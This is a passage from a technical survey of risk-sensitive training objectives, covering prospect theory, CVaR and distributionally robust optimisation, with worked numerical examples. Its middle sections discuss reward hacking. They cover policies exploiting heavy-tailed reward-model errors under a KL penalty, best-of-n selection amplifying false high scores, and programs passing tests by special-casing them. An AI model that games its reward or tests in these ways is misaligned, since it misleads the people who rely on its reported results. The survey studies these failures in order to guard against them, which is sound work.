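Prospect theory's value function alone gives the game a sensible value. With an exponent of 0.88, each prize contributes about 8% less than the one before, and the game is worth as much as a certain $16. Adding the weighting function makes the total infinite. For large $n$, each further toss multiplies the felt value of the prize by $2^{0.88}$ but divides its decision weight by only $2^{0.61}$, so each prize contributes about 1.2 times as much as the previous one. To avoid this, the exponent of the value function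 must be lower than that of the weighting function (Blavatskyy, 2005, *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*). Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, 0.88 and 0.61, do not meet this condition.

An infinite value might seem excusable for a gamble whose average is infinite too. But Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that a lottery with a finite average can also have infinite value, and that this happens with the parameters Tversky and Kahneman studied. Power-law gains show where the trouble starts. Suppose the chance of a gain above $x$ is $x^{-k}$ for $x\ge 1$, where $k$ is the tail index and a smaller $k$ means a heavier tail. Far out in the tail, the prospect value adds up terms of the form

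$$\int^\infty \big(z^{-k/0.88}\big)^{0.61}\,dz$$

This integral is finite only if $0.61k/0.88$ exceeds 1, so $k$ must be above 1.44, whereas the average is finite whenever $k$ is above 1. With $k=1.4$, for example, the average gain is 3.5 but the prospect value is infinite. Without the value function, the threshold for $k$ rises to 1.64. Prelec's curve falls so slowly near zero that every power-law gain has infinite value, however large $k$ is.

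Chen and Wang collect estimates of tail indices from real data. The indices range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, and from 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. They are below 1 for the returns from some technological innovations. Most of these figures describe losses, for which the threshold is 1.28 under the 1992 estimates. Many are below 1, where the plain average is also infinite. Returns on ordinary financial assets typically have a finite average and much thinner tails. The problem therefore matters for an insurer or a fund that backs inventions, but much less for a stock trader who uses the 1992 curve.

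Real rewards have an upper limit, so in practice the prospect value is always finite. However, it can depend heavily on where the limit is. With a tail index of 1.2, cutting off gains at different caps gives:

| Largest possible gain | Average | Certain gain that feels as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 1 million | 5.7 | 66 |
| 1 billion | 5.9 | 234 |

Raising the cap from a thousand to a billion adds about a quarter to the average but multiplies the certain equivalent by 16. An engineer who sets the cap as a technical detail would therefore also be setting how much risk the agent takes. CVaR over rewards avoids this problem because it leaves out the best outcomes. The worst half of outcomes in the St. Petersburg game all pay $2, so the game's CVaR at α = 0.5 is $2.

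The usual remedy is a weighting function with a bounded slope. If the slope of $w$ is at most $L$, then $w(p)$ is at most $Lp$, and the value of the gains is at most $L$ times their average felt value. Prashanth and colleagues use this condition to guarantee a finite value when the average felt gains and losses are finite. Rieger and Wang also propose a replacement weighting function that keeps the value finite, and identify distributions and parameters for which the existing functions do too. The bounded-slope functions that Lepel and Barakat allow include $w(p)=p+\lambda p(1-p)$ with λ between −1 and 1, which at most doubles a small probability.

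A bounded slope prevents infinite values but does not remove the preference for rare gains. The polynomial weighting still ranks Long shot ahead of Steady.

### Gambling on, and being exploited

An agent with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero turns down a fair coin flip for one point, because the possible loss counts more than twice as much as the gain. But it may accept a series of such flips. In *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012), Barberis showed that a plan for when to stop can turn a series of even bets into something like a lottery ticket, with a small chance of a large gain.

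For example, the agent could plan to keep flipping until it is either 1 point down or 99 points up. With a fair coin, it has a 1% chance of reaching 99 first. The prospect value of the plan is

$$0.055\times 99^{0.88}-2.25\times 0.945\times 1^{0.88}\approx 1.0$$

This is better than the zero it gets by not playing, so the agent starts. Most likely, it is soon 1 point down, where it planned to stop. Stopping there has a value of −2.25, but a new plan to continue until it is 2 down or 98 up has a value of about −0.8, so the agent continues. At 2 points down it faces a similar choice and continues again.

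In Barberis's casino model, a gambler is offered a fixed number of fair bets, and the reference point stays at the money the gambler brought in. Barberis called gamblers naive if they don't foresee that they will change their plan. Naive gamblers often plan to leave if they are losing, then stay when they do lose. Gamblers who foresee the change but can't commit to their original plan may refuse to enter the casino at all.

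Ebert and Strack proved in *Until the Bitter End* (2015) that a naive agent may never stop gambling. At any level of wealth, the agent is attracted to a small enough bet with a rare large gain and a common small loss, and it can create such a bet by choosing when to stop. The proof requires that the agent can stop at any level of a continuously changing gamble, that it can't commit to a plan, and that its probability weighting is strong enough relative to its loss aversion. The 1992 curve always meets the last requirement because its slope at zero is infinite.

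Bounding the slope removes only part of the problem. Once the agent is well ahead, it stays ahead even if it loses a small bet, so loss aversion no longer matters. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of winning 9 points and a 90% chance of losing 1. The polynomial weighting changes these probabilities to weights of about 20% and 80%, so the agent values the bet at about one point, although its average payoff is zero.

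These results apply to agents that replan as they go. A policy trained on the prospect value of a whole episode, with its running total as an input, carries out the plan that looked best at the start. In the example, it would stop once it was 1 point down. A system that searches for the best plan before every action, using the same reference point, would keep flipping. Designers can therefore avoid endless gambling by fixing the policy in advance, but the fixed policy would still accept any lottery-like gamble that looked good at the start.

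Someone who sets the odds can exploit this weighting. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-Neutral Firms Can Extract Unbounded Profits from Consumers with Prospect Theory Preferences*, proved the result in their title for commonly used versions of the theory. Suppose a seller offers a 1% chance of winning $1,000, and the customer pays a fee only if they lose. With the 1992 parameters, the customer accepts any fee up to $15.80, and at that fee the seller makes about $5.64 on average. If the seller multiplies both the prize and the fee by a thousand, the customer still accepts and the average profit is a thousand times larger.

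The result requires a seller who can honour any prize and a customer who can pay any fee. Limits on wealth therefore cap the profit, but they don't make it zero. In this case, the bounded slope of the polynomial weighting protects the customer. With that weighting and the same value function, the highest fee the customer will accept falls to about $5.79, and the seller loses money on the offer.

### A gridworld with a million-point cell

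Lepel and Barakat give a simulated example of an agent seeking a rare gain. On a five-by-five grid, each ordinary step loses 10 points and reaching the goal in the far corner gives 50,000. Two cells carry a penalty of 1,000. A third cell gives one million points with probability 0.01 and otherwise takes away 1,000. The agent trained on CPT headed for the third cell much more often than one trained on an exponential utility.

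They attribute this partly to the weighting function, which appears to multiply small probabilities by four, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The third cell has an average payoff of +9,010, so an agent trained on the plain average should visit it too, but they didn't test one. Their value function, with an exponent of 0.6, also favors the route through the cell without any probability weighting. It gives about 686 to a route that passes through the cell and then reaches the goal, and about 659 to the safe route.

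The agent used for comparison was also extremely cautious. With a risk coefficient of 0.1 and penalties of 1,000, the cell's value under entropic risk is −999.9, so the 1% chance of a million adds only 0.1 points. The gridworld shows that CPT and extreme risk aversion can lead to different routes. It doesn't show that CPT takes risks a designer would regret, which a cell with a negative average payoff would test.

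### When the large gain is a scoring error

So far the rewards have been accurate. Training usually relies on a proxy reward, and very high scores may come from mistakes in the scoring. Suppose Long shot's 200 is such a mistake and the outcome is really worth −50. Its true average is then 7.42, well below Steady's 10. If training also finds a way to produce the mistake twice as often, the figures change as follows:

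| Measure of Long shot | Mistake in 1% of outcomes | Mistake in 2% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| Prospect weighting alone | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| CVaR at α = 0.10 | 8 | 8 |
| True average | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Prospect weighting ranks Long shot first from the start and rewards the policy for making the mistake more common. Training on the average has the same fault to a lesser degree. It puts Steady ahead by only a tenth of a point in the first column and puts Long shot ahead in the second.

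CVaR leaves out the false gain, so training on it doesn't push the policy to produce either more or fewer of them. With the true rewards, Long shot's CVaR in the first column would be 2.2 instead of 8. With the value at 8, maximizing CVaR would select Long shot over a certain 7.5, even though Long shot's true average is lower and its worst outcomes are far worse.

Errors of this kind can defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model is trained to please a reward model that was itself fitted to people's judgements. Trainers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies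 have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, yet are no better than the base model in true utility. (A heavy tail is one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential.)

The construction makes huge errors slightly more common. For the same gain in average score, the KL penalty gets smaller as the errors become larger and rarer. Suppose an error above $x$ has probability $x^{-3}$. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces errors above one million in one response in 100,000, it gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003.

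That result is for the plain average. The 1992 weighting curve would treat the one-in-100,000 event as if its probability were 89 in 100,000, and the second policy would gain nearly 2,000 points instead of 15. If the error's tail index were 1.4, the prospect value would be infinite for both good and bad policies.

In theory, light-tailed errors are less of a concern. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on text written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify.

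They also searched directly for text with an unusually high reward. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-reward text they found, the policy would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This result is reassuring for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and reward models have changed a great deal since 2024.

Light tails aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the response. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, whose true utility is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large upward errors, so selecting harder on the score never raises quality above middling. (The paper gives the limit of the true utility as 0, but it is 1, because the better middling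 responses can reach the same score with a smaller error.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why earlier work found that heavy optimisation lowered true quality, even though the reward models they tested themselves look light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines how much damage optimisation does. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, and they give an example of harmful over-optimisation when only the gap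 is heavy-tailed. The first conclusion fits poorly with the middling-quality example, which may be largely because the theories allow different kinds of dependence.

A trainer can remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward. This is harmless when large scores carry no extra information, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can be harmful when they do. A trading agent with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large gain as for a huge one, and the same penalty for a large loss as for ruin.

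### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Best-of-$n$ sampling puts extra weight on the good tail without training. The model produces $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This corresponds to a distortion objective with $w(u)=u^n$, whose slope is $n$ at the best outcome. No response can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, which limits how much selection can amplify a rare scoring error.

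*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when reward tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ, which includes some heavy tails, the expected top score among $n$ samples grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Best-of-$n$ therefore avoids the most severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found with a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails, which are heavier.

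Selection can still make the results worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers, where a reward model scores each response. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

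$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 7 samples. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it takes about 3,000. A modest change in the spread of wrong answers can therefore decide whether selection is safe at the scale a developer uses. (The formula is an approximation based on extreme values, so the exact best $n$ may differ.)

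*Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise identifies rare, extreme proxy scores as a cause of reward hacking when a method shifts probability towards the top of the reward distribution. It measures the tail separately for each prompt, since high scores may be common on one prompt and exponentially rare on another. The paper caps rewards at 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the cap. This differs from the meaning of "heavy tail" for unbounded rewards, and confusing the two would lead a reader to misjudge which prompts have rare extreme scores.

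### Taking CVaR over reward functions

CVaR can protect against scoring errors if it is computed over several plausible reward functions. The trainer calculates a policy's average return under each function, then trains the policy to raise the mean of the lowest few averages. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) used this approach with reward functions inferred from demonstrations, and balanced the policy's overall expected return against its CVaR over those functions.

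Suppose the designer thinks that Long shot's rare outcome is equally likely to be worth 200 or −50. Long shot's average is 9.92 if the outcome is worth 200 and 7.42 if it is worth −50. CVaR over these two averages at α = 0.5 is the lower of the two, 7.42. A certain 7.5 now ranks ahead of Long shot, as it should if the rare outcome is worth −50. Ordinary CVaR over outcomes ranked Long shot higher because it was based only on the recorded scores.

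This works only if at least one of the reward functions scores the rare outcome correctly. Five reward models trained on similar data may all score the same bad response highly, and then their worst average would be wrong too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, partly because the models shared errors. The method can also be too cautious, because one badly fitted reward function can rule out a real gain.

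### Searches that keep only their best result

Giving extra weight to rare large gains makes sense when only the best result matters, as in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. A model proposes many formulas, a program checks how well each one fits, and the researcher keeps the best. Bad proposals waste only a little computing time.

In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Landajuela and colleagues (2021) trained on only the top 5% of each batch. Their risk-seeking policy gradient works like CVaR's but uses the best outcomes instead of the worst. Formulas that score above the 95th percentile become more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it, and the rest have no effect. This recovered more of the benchmark formulas than an ordinary policy gradient did. The weighting is bounded, because each formula in the top 5% has a weight of 20, and a check on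 fresh data can catch a formula that fits only by chance.

Language-model training has a similar case in pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The slope of this function, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, shows how much training on pass@k values a small improvement on a problem, compared with training on the average pass rate:

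| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | 1992 weighting for gains | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | below 0.001 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 99% | below 0.001 | 4.9 | 20 |

Here, favouring the good tail directs training towards hard problems, while applying CVaR to each problem separately does the opposite. The 1992 curve does some of both. Pass@k is the most useful of the three for a model that has to find one working proof or program. For a model that gets only one attempt, pass@k's near-zero slope at a 50% success rate is a serious drawback.

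Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, handle this by starting with a large $k$ and reducing it during training. They report that larger values help a model solve harder problems, and that reducing $k$ improves results for both single attempts and groups of attempts. For rewards that aren't pass/fail, their method maximizes the expected best score among $k$ attempts, often called max@k.

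Another approach keeps more of the signal from medium-difficulty problems. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective that lies between the average and the maximum reward. This objective is entropic risk with the sign reversed, so good outcomes dominate. With a coefficient of 4, a problem solved 1% of the time would get 8.7 times the usual weight. A problem solved half the time would get 0.5 times the usual weight, compared with 0.06 times under pass@8. In tests on mathematical problems, the objective improved pass@k without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

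These gains all depend on a checker that is hard to fool. If a program passes the tests by special-casing them, pass@k rewards that trick especially strongly on hard problems, where a single pass counts most. A model that rarely finds a genuine solution to a problem may find the trick first.

### What separates harm from benefit

Long shot's value depends on whether the user can discard failures. A user who has to accept the first result receives 9.92 on average, slightly less than with Steady, whatever weight the training objective put on the 200. If the user can run it eight times and keep the best result, the average rises to 22.8, because there is a 7.7% chance of seeing the 200 at least once. In that case, the extra weight on the rare gain reflects what the user actually receives.

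The gain also has to be real. If every recorded 200 is really worth −50, keeping the best-scoring of eight runs lowers the true average to 3.5, compared with 7.4 for a single run. Choosing among eight runs still beats a certain 10 on average if fewer than about two thirds of the recorded 200s are false. Training can raise that share if false successes are easier to produce than real ones, so checking only before training isn't enough. A designer needs a separate test of the highest-scoring results throughout training, before anyone acts on them.

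A bounded multiplier limits the damage from undetected errors, but the limit is weaker when $k$ is large or the top fraction is very small. The multiplier in pass@8 is clearly justified for a system that will have eight attempts. The multiplier from the 1992 weighting curve is not tied to the number of attempts, and it is largest for the events that designers have had the fewest chances to check.

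## When does training on the worst outcomes fail?

CVaR can protect a group of people even when nobody has recorded who belongs to it, because CVaR can be read as a worst case. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for finding the decision with the best worst-case performance over a set of candidate distributions, called the ambiguity set (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). For CVaR, the ambiguity set contains every reweighting that makes no example count more than 1/α times as much as before, which is the same set used in the discussion of coherence.

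### Protection without group labels

With $n$ examples and losses $\ell_i$, this reading of CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Moving weight from an example with a smaller loss to one with a larger loss never lowers the weighted sum. The sum is therefore largest when the αn examples with the largest losses have weights at the cap and the rest have a weight of zero, and it then equals the average loss over the worst α share of examples.

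The average loss of a group that makes up a share $s$ of the data puts a weight of $1/(sn)$ on each member and zero on everyone else. If $s$ is at least α, these weights are within the cap, so the group's average loss can't exceed CVaR, which is the maximum over all weights within the cap. This holds for every such group, including overlapping groups and groups that nobody thought to define.

Wong and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes, one of which made up 10% of the training examples but most of the test examples. A model trained on the average loss classified 20% of the test examples correctly, compared with 59% for a model trained on CVaR at α = 0.1. This is a large improvement, but 59% is still poor for two classes.

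The guarantee is only an upper limit, and it can be far above any group's actual loss. Suppose a tenth of examples have a loss of 2, the rest have a loss of 0, and the high-loss examples are equally common among men and women. CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2, but the average loss is 0.2 for both men and women. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) therefore warns that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest loss on its worst-off group.

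### Right-or-wrong scoring

The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, its CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, as with pass/fail rewards. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore also has the lowest CVaR, as Zhai and colleagues prove. Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved a similar result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) for ambiguity sets based on f-divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ.

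Suppose two classifiers each make ten mistakes on 100 people. One makes all ten in a group of 20, and the other spreads them evenly across all 100 people. At α = 0.2, both have a CVaR of 0.5, but the group's error rate is 50% with the first classifier and 10% with the second.

Trainers usually minimise a smooth loss, such as log loss, and count errors only afterwards. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training on common smooth losses can lead to the same decisions as ordinary training. In the opening section's CVaR example, tail training changed a forecast from 80% to about 61% but didn't change which outcome the model considered more likely. Hu and colleagues also show that for less flexible models with two classes, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

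CVaR training on log loss can still give a limited model a different decision boundary, and some groups may benefit. But when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, you can't tell from the CVaR of two deterministic classifiers which one treats a group better.

One remedy is to reweight whole groups instead of individual examples. Hu and colleagues let the adversary change only the proportions of known classes or subclasses. On a letter-recognition dataset, this reduced the error under the worst class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Reweighting individual examples reduced the error under the worst proportions only to 34.7%. It also had a higher ordinary error than training on the average loss in all eight of their datasets with shifting class proportions. However, reweighting groups requires group labels, and CVaR was meant to work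 without them.

Zhai and colleagues keep the individual weights and randomize the classifier. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has more than a 20% chance of an error, so CVaR falls to 0.2.

Boosting can build such a collection. Each new model trains with extra weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong, and a linear programme then sets how often to use each model. On four datasets, the random mixtures had a much lower CVaR than a single model when α was small. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long.

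The improvement depends on averaging over the random choice of model before looking for the worst examples. In the five-model example, a tenth of all decisions are still wrong, so CVaR over individual decisions remains 1. Randomisation spreads the errors across more people, which may be fairer, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors. Zhai and colleagues found that it improved performance on the worst examples by lowering accuracy for the majority. They also point out that a rejected credit applicant could keep reapplying until a randomly chosen model approved them.

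### When the model fits every training example

A large network can fit its training data so closely that no example has a high loss. If it gives at least 99.9% probability to the correct label of every training example, its average loss and its CVaR at any α are both at most about 0.001. The network may still be wrong 40% of the time on new members of a small group. Reweighting the training losses can't reveal this, because the errors appear only on new data.

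Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made this point in 2020. Their remedy was to stop training early or use stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit individual examples. Either way, the network still makes some errors on the training data for the objective to act on.

Early stopping requires choosing when to stop, and in *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) that choice mattered a great deal. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 21 points under CVaR and 9 points under average training. The researchers chose the best model using a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing without those labels, for example by the lowest CVaR on the validation set, but found no satisfactory method. In practice, then, CVaR may remove the need for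 group labels during training but still require them for choosing a model.

Measuring the tail on examples the model hasn't trained on helps when the model can memorise its training data. The boosting method does this on most of its datasets by using separate validation data to set how often each model is used. Training in a single pass also helps, because the model hasn't yet memorised the examples whose losses determine the tail. Reinforcement learning that keeps generating new episodes has the same advantage.

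### Wrong labels fill the tail

A model that has learned the right answer has a large loss on a mislabelled example. So if 5% of labels are wrong and α is 0.05, the 5% of examples on which a good model has the largest losses will be almost all mislabelled.

The effect on forecasts can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the right answers are easy to learn, a share $\nu$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the model can't tell which ones. The model gives probability $p$ to the right answer. While $p$ is above one half and $\nu$ is below α, the tail contains all the wrongly labelled examples and is filled up with correctly labelled ones:

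$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\nu}{\alpha}\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)+\Big(1-\frac{\nu}{\alpha}\Big)\big(-\ln p\big)$$

This is lowest at $p=1-\nu/\alpha$, so the best forecast falls to 50% when the fraction of wrong labels reaches $\alpha/2$. It stays at 50% if more labels are wrong, because a forecast below 50% would give the correctly labelled examples larger losses, and they would fill the tail instead.

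| Share of wrong labels | Best forecast under the average | Best forecast under CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% | 80% |
| 2% | 98% | 60% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |

At α = 0.05, it therefore takes only 2.5% wrong labels to make a coin flip the best forecast for every example.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues closely matches this calculation. They trained simple classifiers on two clusters of points with some labels flipped, then tested them on correct labels. CVaR used α = 0.3, so the predicted breaking point is 15% wrong labels. With about 10% of labels flipped (the paper's 20% noise level), the CVaR model was 91% accurate. With about 15% flipped (the 30% level), its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 95% for training on the average. At that level, the CVaR model's average loss on the correct labels was 0.69, the same as forecasting 50% for every point. Even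 its CVaR on the correct labels was worse, at 0.70 compared with 0.56 for average training.

Zhai and colleagues found the same weakness in COMPAS, a real dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using 5,049 training examples. CVaR training was less accurate than average training, and its accuracy fluctuated. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the largest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. CVaR training on the rest was accurate and stable. This alone doesn't prove that bad labels were the cause, because the procedure may also have removed hard examples with correct labels. The stronger evidence is that flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made average training only slightly worse but CVaR training much worse.

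### Discarding the largest losses

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization). At each step it drops the largest fraction ε of the losses in the batch and applies CVaR to the rest. With a batch of 200, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it drops the two largest losses and trains on roughly the next 20. The dropped examples stay in the dataset and may count in a later step if their losses fall.

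DORO chooses what to discard by loss alone, so it can't distinguish a mislabelled face from a correctly labelled face of an unusual kind. It also loses CVaR's guarantee for small groups, because a group no larger than the discarded share, ε, could be discarded entirely. In CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. The best ε for worst-group accuracy in one test was 0.5%, but several other tests used 1%, which is larger than the whole group.

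Zhai and colleagues do prove a weaker guarantee. If ε is at least the true share of outliers, every group that makes up at least α of the clean data has an average loss no greater than the larger of

$$3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO objective and σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 3σ. No group that large can have an average loss above about 3.2σ in any case, so the guarantee adds little at these settings.

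The experimental results are more encouraging. The third dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

| Worst-group accuracy | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Plain CVaR clearly improved worst-group accuracy only on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. DORO did best on all three datasets, but its lead on COMPAS was tiny and the uncertainty on CivilComments was several percentage points. Zhai and colleagues also chose α and ε by worst-group accuracy, and DORO had one more setting to tune than CVaR.

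DORO also did best on CelebA at an α of 0.25, much larger than the value of about 0.008 needed for CVaR's guarantee to cover the smallest group. At 0.25, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data, so it doesn't explain why smaller groups benefited too.

The same conflict between protecting hard cases and ignoring bad data arises in other methods. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) replaces the strict worst case with a smoother aversion to uncertainty about the distribution. This still puts too much emphasis on outliers, so the paper adds a filter like DORO's. Li, Beirami and colleagues extend their tilted losses to data with both mislabelled examples and rare classes, using a negative tilt within each class to suppress the mislabelled examples and a positive tilt across classes to protect the rare ones. This avoids discarding a whole rare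 class, but it requires knowing the classes.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm has no proof that it gets close to the best solution and no proven limit on its running time. They treat corruption of the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. Their ambiguity set lets inputs move a limited average distance instead of letting some examples count more. For certain models based on a linear score, preparing for such changes means penalizing the size of the model's weights. Their algorithm uses robust estimates of averages to limit the influence of corrupted examples. If a share ε of the data is corrupted, the error in the objective is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound.

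This guarantee is stronger than DORO's, but it addresses a different problem. It protects against slightly altered inputs, which doesn't protect a small group on which the model performs badly. It also doesn't cover neural networks.

### Disasters that never appear in the data

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 episodes. A trainer would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. CVaR at the 5% level multiplies the weight of the worst 5% of sampled episodes by 20, so it can't give any weight to an event that hasn't been sampled.

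Suppose an event occurs in one of every 10,000 episodes and costs 10,000 points, while every other episode costs nothing. The true CVaR of the cost at α = 0.05 is 20. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 episodes don't contain the event, so they give an estimate of 0. A sample that contains it once gives an estimate of 200. The policy would therefore appear safe in most training runs, and in most of the others its risk would appear ten times too high. When the event is missing from the sample, neither a smaller α nor any other way of weighting the same episodes helps.

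Importance sampling helps if the trainer can make the event more likely by a known factor. If the event is made 100 times more likely, so that it occurs in 1 episode in 100, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten such episodes. Weighting each at a hundredth of an ordinary episode gives an estimate close to the correct 20. Like Greenberg and colleagues' sampler, the method requires control over the training conditions, and its estimate is only as accurate as the simulation of the disaster.

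A hard constraint, such as a speed limit or a forbidden command, needs no examples of the disaster. But it works only against dangers the designer has foreseen, and if it is too broad, it also blocks useful behaviour. An ambiguity set that lets inputs change, like the one for linear models, includes cases missing from the data. But these are altered versions of cases in the data, and the designer has to decide how much they can change. An entirely new kind of accident may be well outside the set.

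### Giving up large gains for small improvements

Even with clean data and a well-sampled tail, training on CVaR can produce an overly cautious policy, because improving outcomes above VaR doesn't raise CVaR. Suppose one policy earns 1 point in its worst 5% of episodes and 2 points in the rest, while another earns 0.9 in its worst 5% and 50 in the rest. At α = 0.05, the first policy's CVaR is 0.1 points higher, although it averages 1.95 points and the second averages 47.5.

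Adding the average to the objective limits this sacrifice. If CVaR has a weight of λ and the average has a weight of $1-\lambda$, the mixture accepts a loss in the average only when

$$\text{loss in average}<\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times\text{gain in CVaR}$$

With equal weights on the average and CVaR, training gives up at most one point of average for each point of CVaR gained, and with λ = 0.9 it gives up at most nine. In the example above, the second policy scores higher on the mixture unless λ is above 0.998.

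Moghimi and Ku's trading results fit this rule. Moving from their equal mixture to pure CVaR would have lowered average reward by 0.55 points and raised CVaR by only 0.47.

Mixing CVaR with the average is less effective against bad labels. In the simple case above, with 5% wrong labels and α = 0.05, an equal mixture still makes 50% the best forecast. The wrongly labelled examples get half the weight through CVaR and another 2.5% through the average, so they outweigh the correct ones. Reducing λ to 0.25 raises the best forecast to 71%, still far below the 95% that the average alone gives.

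## What has risk-averse training done for language models?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to raise its score from a reward model, minus the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. For example, $G$ is 1.5 if the reward is 2, β is 0.05 and training has made the response about 22,000 times as likely (a log ratio of 10).

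Standard RLHF maximises the average of $G$. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method by Dai and colleagues, adds a second model that scores harmfulness. It maximises average reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains. Limiting the harm score of each response would be safer, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, because the limit has to hold for every possible response.

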